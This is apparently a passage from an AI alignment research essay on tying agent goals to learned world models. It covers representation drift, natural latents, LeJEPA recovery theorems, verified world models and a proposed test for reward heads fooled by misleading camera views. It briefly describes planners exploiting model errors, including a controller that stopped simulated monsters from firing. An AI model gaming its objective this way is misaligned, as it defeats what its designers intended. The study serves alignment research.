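**Stability.** Representation drift is a mild ontological crisis that can happen many times in one training run. In Nabi's language-model experiment, newly fitted probes still worked perfectly after the old direction had shifted, which shows why representation and reference need separate tests. Refitting the objective usually repairs this kind of drift, but, as with carbon-14, someone still has to decide whether a new feature matters to the goal, such as a wrist angle that the old representation ignored.

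Search can break the link between an objective and what it refers to even if the model never changes, as it did when Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found a way to stop the monsters in its simulated environment from firing. The known protections mostly keep the planner close to recorded experience. They would not help the diamond maximiser, since the best ways to turn a universe into diamond are unlikely to resemble that experience.

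### Natural abstractions

The hopeful reading of these results is that attaching a goal to a learned model is often easy. The model usually represents the relevant variables, a linear probe can often read them, and a small network trained on a few hundred labels or on frame order can turn them into a usable objective. One explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. Wentworth's remark about trees is an informal version of it.

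*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes the idea mathematically. A variable is a natural latent over two parts of the world if it accounts for everything they have in common and can be worked out from either part alone. The first condition means that once you know the variable, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other.

The bias of a bent coin is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 tosses. If you know the bias, one batch doesn't help you predict the other, and either batch alone gives you the bias to within a few percentage points. The exact sequence of heads and tails in the first batch isn't a natural latent, because you can't recover it from the second.

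The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's latent variable can be translated into another's. The same guarantee applies between an old theory and a new one, so a goal stated over natural latents has some protection against an ontological crisis. It only ensures that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

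The position of a red block is a good candidate for a concept that different learners would share, since either of two cameras can reveal it. "In the bin" is less clear for a block that hangs over the rim. People decide what counts as "in the bin" for their own purposes, and another learner has no particular reason to put the boundary in the same place.

### When training recovers the true variables

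Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a more specific result about the kind of training that LeWorldModel uses. LeJEPA is a simpler method without actions. It pulls together the latents of two related views, such as neighbouring frames, and uses the same Gaussian penalty. The theorem shows that in certain worlds the best possible encoder recovers the true variables behind the images exactly, except for a rotation or reflection. It assumes that:

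- the true variables are independent, and each changes independently of the others;
- the variables have the same distribution in both views;
- each variable's new value is a function of its old value plus independent noise;
- the variables are Gaussian;
- the latent has exactly as many numbers as there are true variables.

The proof depends on how well a distorted variable can be predicted. Let z be one true variable, and let ρ be the correlation between its values in the two views. Any encoder output with mean 0 and variance 1 splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the variance that add up to 1. The correlation between its values in the two views is then

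w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while a purely quadratic one has 0.81. For a single variable, the training loss is 2 minus twice the correlation, so it is 0.2 for the linear output and 0.38 for the quadratic one. Any nonlinearity raises the loss, so the encoder minimizes it by keeping its output linear in the variable.

Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse. For worlds that meet the first three assumptions, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this kind of training always gives a linear result.

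When training falls slightly short of the best loss, the recovery is approximate. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the latents' covariance is off by ε, the average squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the bound is about 0.06 when ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 when ρ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weaker for neighbouring video frames, which are very similar. However, recovery in the paper's robot-arm test improved as ρ rose.

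The result also helps with planning. If rotating the whole space doesn't change the cost, the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the true variables. Rotation preserves the distance to a goal latent from the same encoder, so under these assumptions plain distance would work as intended.

By contrast, a goal such as "the block is in the bin, wherever the arm is" requires the designer to know which direction in the latent space represents the block. The theorem does not identify that direction, so the designer still needs labels, but not many. Without noise, about as many labelled frames as there are latent dimensions would be enough to find it.

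The assumptions seem unrealistic for most robot tasks. A block moves with the gripper that holds it, so the two positions aren't independent. In TwoRoom, the wall makes the dot's sideways movement depend on its height, and LeWorldModel represents the two true variables with 192 numbers. Klindt and colleagues leave mismatched dimensions as an open problem. Spreading two coordinates over many more dimensions may partly explain why You and colleagues found that TwoRoom's latents lie on a curved surface.

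Klindt and colleagues tested how much the theory's assumptions matter, using Reacher, whose arm has two joint angles. A linear map recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95 when they sampled pairs of angles to fit the theory, but the total R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used frames from recordings of an agent performing the task. The recordings break several assumptions at once, so the test can't isolate which one lowered the R². Straight paths in the recording-trained encoder's latent space also corresponded to longer movements of the real joints. They recommend collecting data with exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions.

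### Specifying the goal in a model built for checking

Another approach is to build the world model from the beginning so that a precise goal can refer to its states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. The designer, or a language model, writes the goal as a logical formula, which software converts into a reward. The agent learns its policy on the latent states of a model that a verifier can analyse. The verifier is a program that checks the model's possible behaviours against the formula. It returns a certificate that covers both whether the behaviour satisfies the formula and how closely the latent model matches the environment.

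In Delgrange's example, a robot delivering a package in a warehouse has the goal "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". A logical formula can express "always" directly, which is hard to do with a distance to a goal image. If the robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there, the verifier should mark that route as uncertified. This would also limit the planner's ability to exploit errors in the model.

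Much of this is still a plan. Learning policies for the usual temporal logic is intractable in general, and Delgrange recommends a version that discounts the future. Verification may be too slow to repeat often, and errors can grow when the specification or the latent states drift. The formula defines "always" and "eventually" but not "collision", so something still has to decide which latent states count as collisions. A classifier that learned this from human labels could have the same faults as any other reward head.

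### When people can't check the answer

The doubtful reading is based on the fact that several of the successful repairs needed true positions, a success signal, or the quantities in the benchmark's own success test. In each of these cases, the designers already knew the right answer and could measure whether the repair had worked.

Temporal distances are a partial exception, but someone still has to specify the goal in another way, usually with a photograph. The largest gains also came from worlds with very few variables.

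The ontology identification problem was posed with goals in mind that are harder to check than these. If nobody can tell whether a plan protected the diamond, nobody can label it or stage the comparisons that expose a bad reward head on a robot arm. Success in TwoRoom is therefore weak evidence about such cases. This doesn't show that objectives will fail there, since a reward head might well generalise from the easy cases as its designers intended.

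An engineer could run a modest test in a simulator by labelling success from a single camera that some arrangements fool, such as a block held in front of the bin, and leaving those arrangements out of the training data. The world model would also see a second camera angle, so its latent would contain the block's true position. After training, the engineer would score the misleading arrangements with the reward head. Rejecting them would mean the head has learned to read the block's position, while accepting them would mean it has learned to predict what the labeller would have seen.
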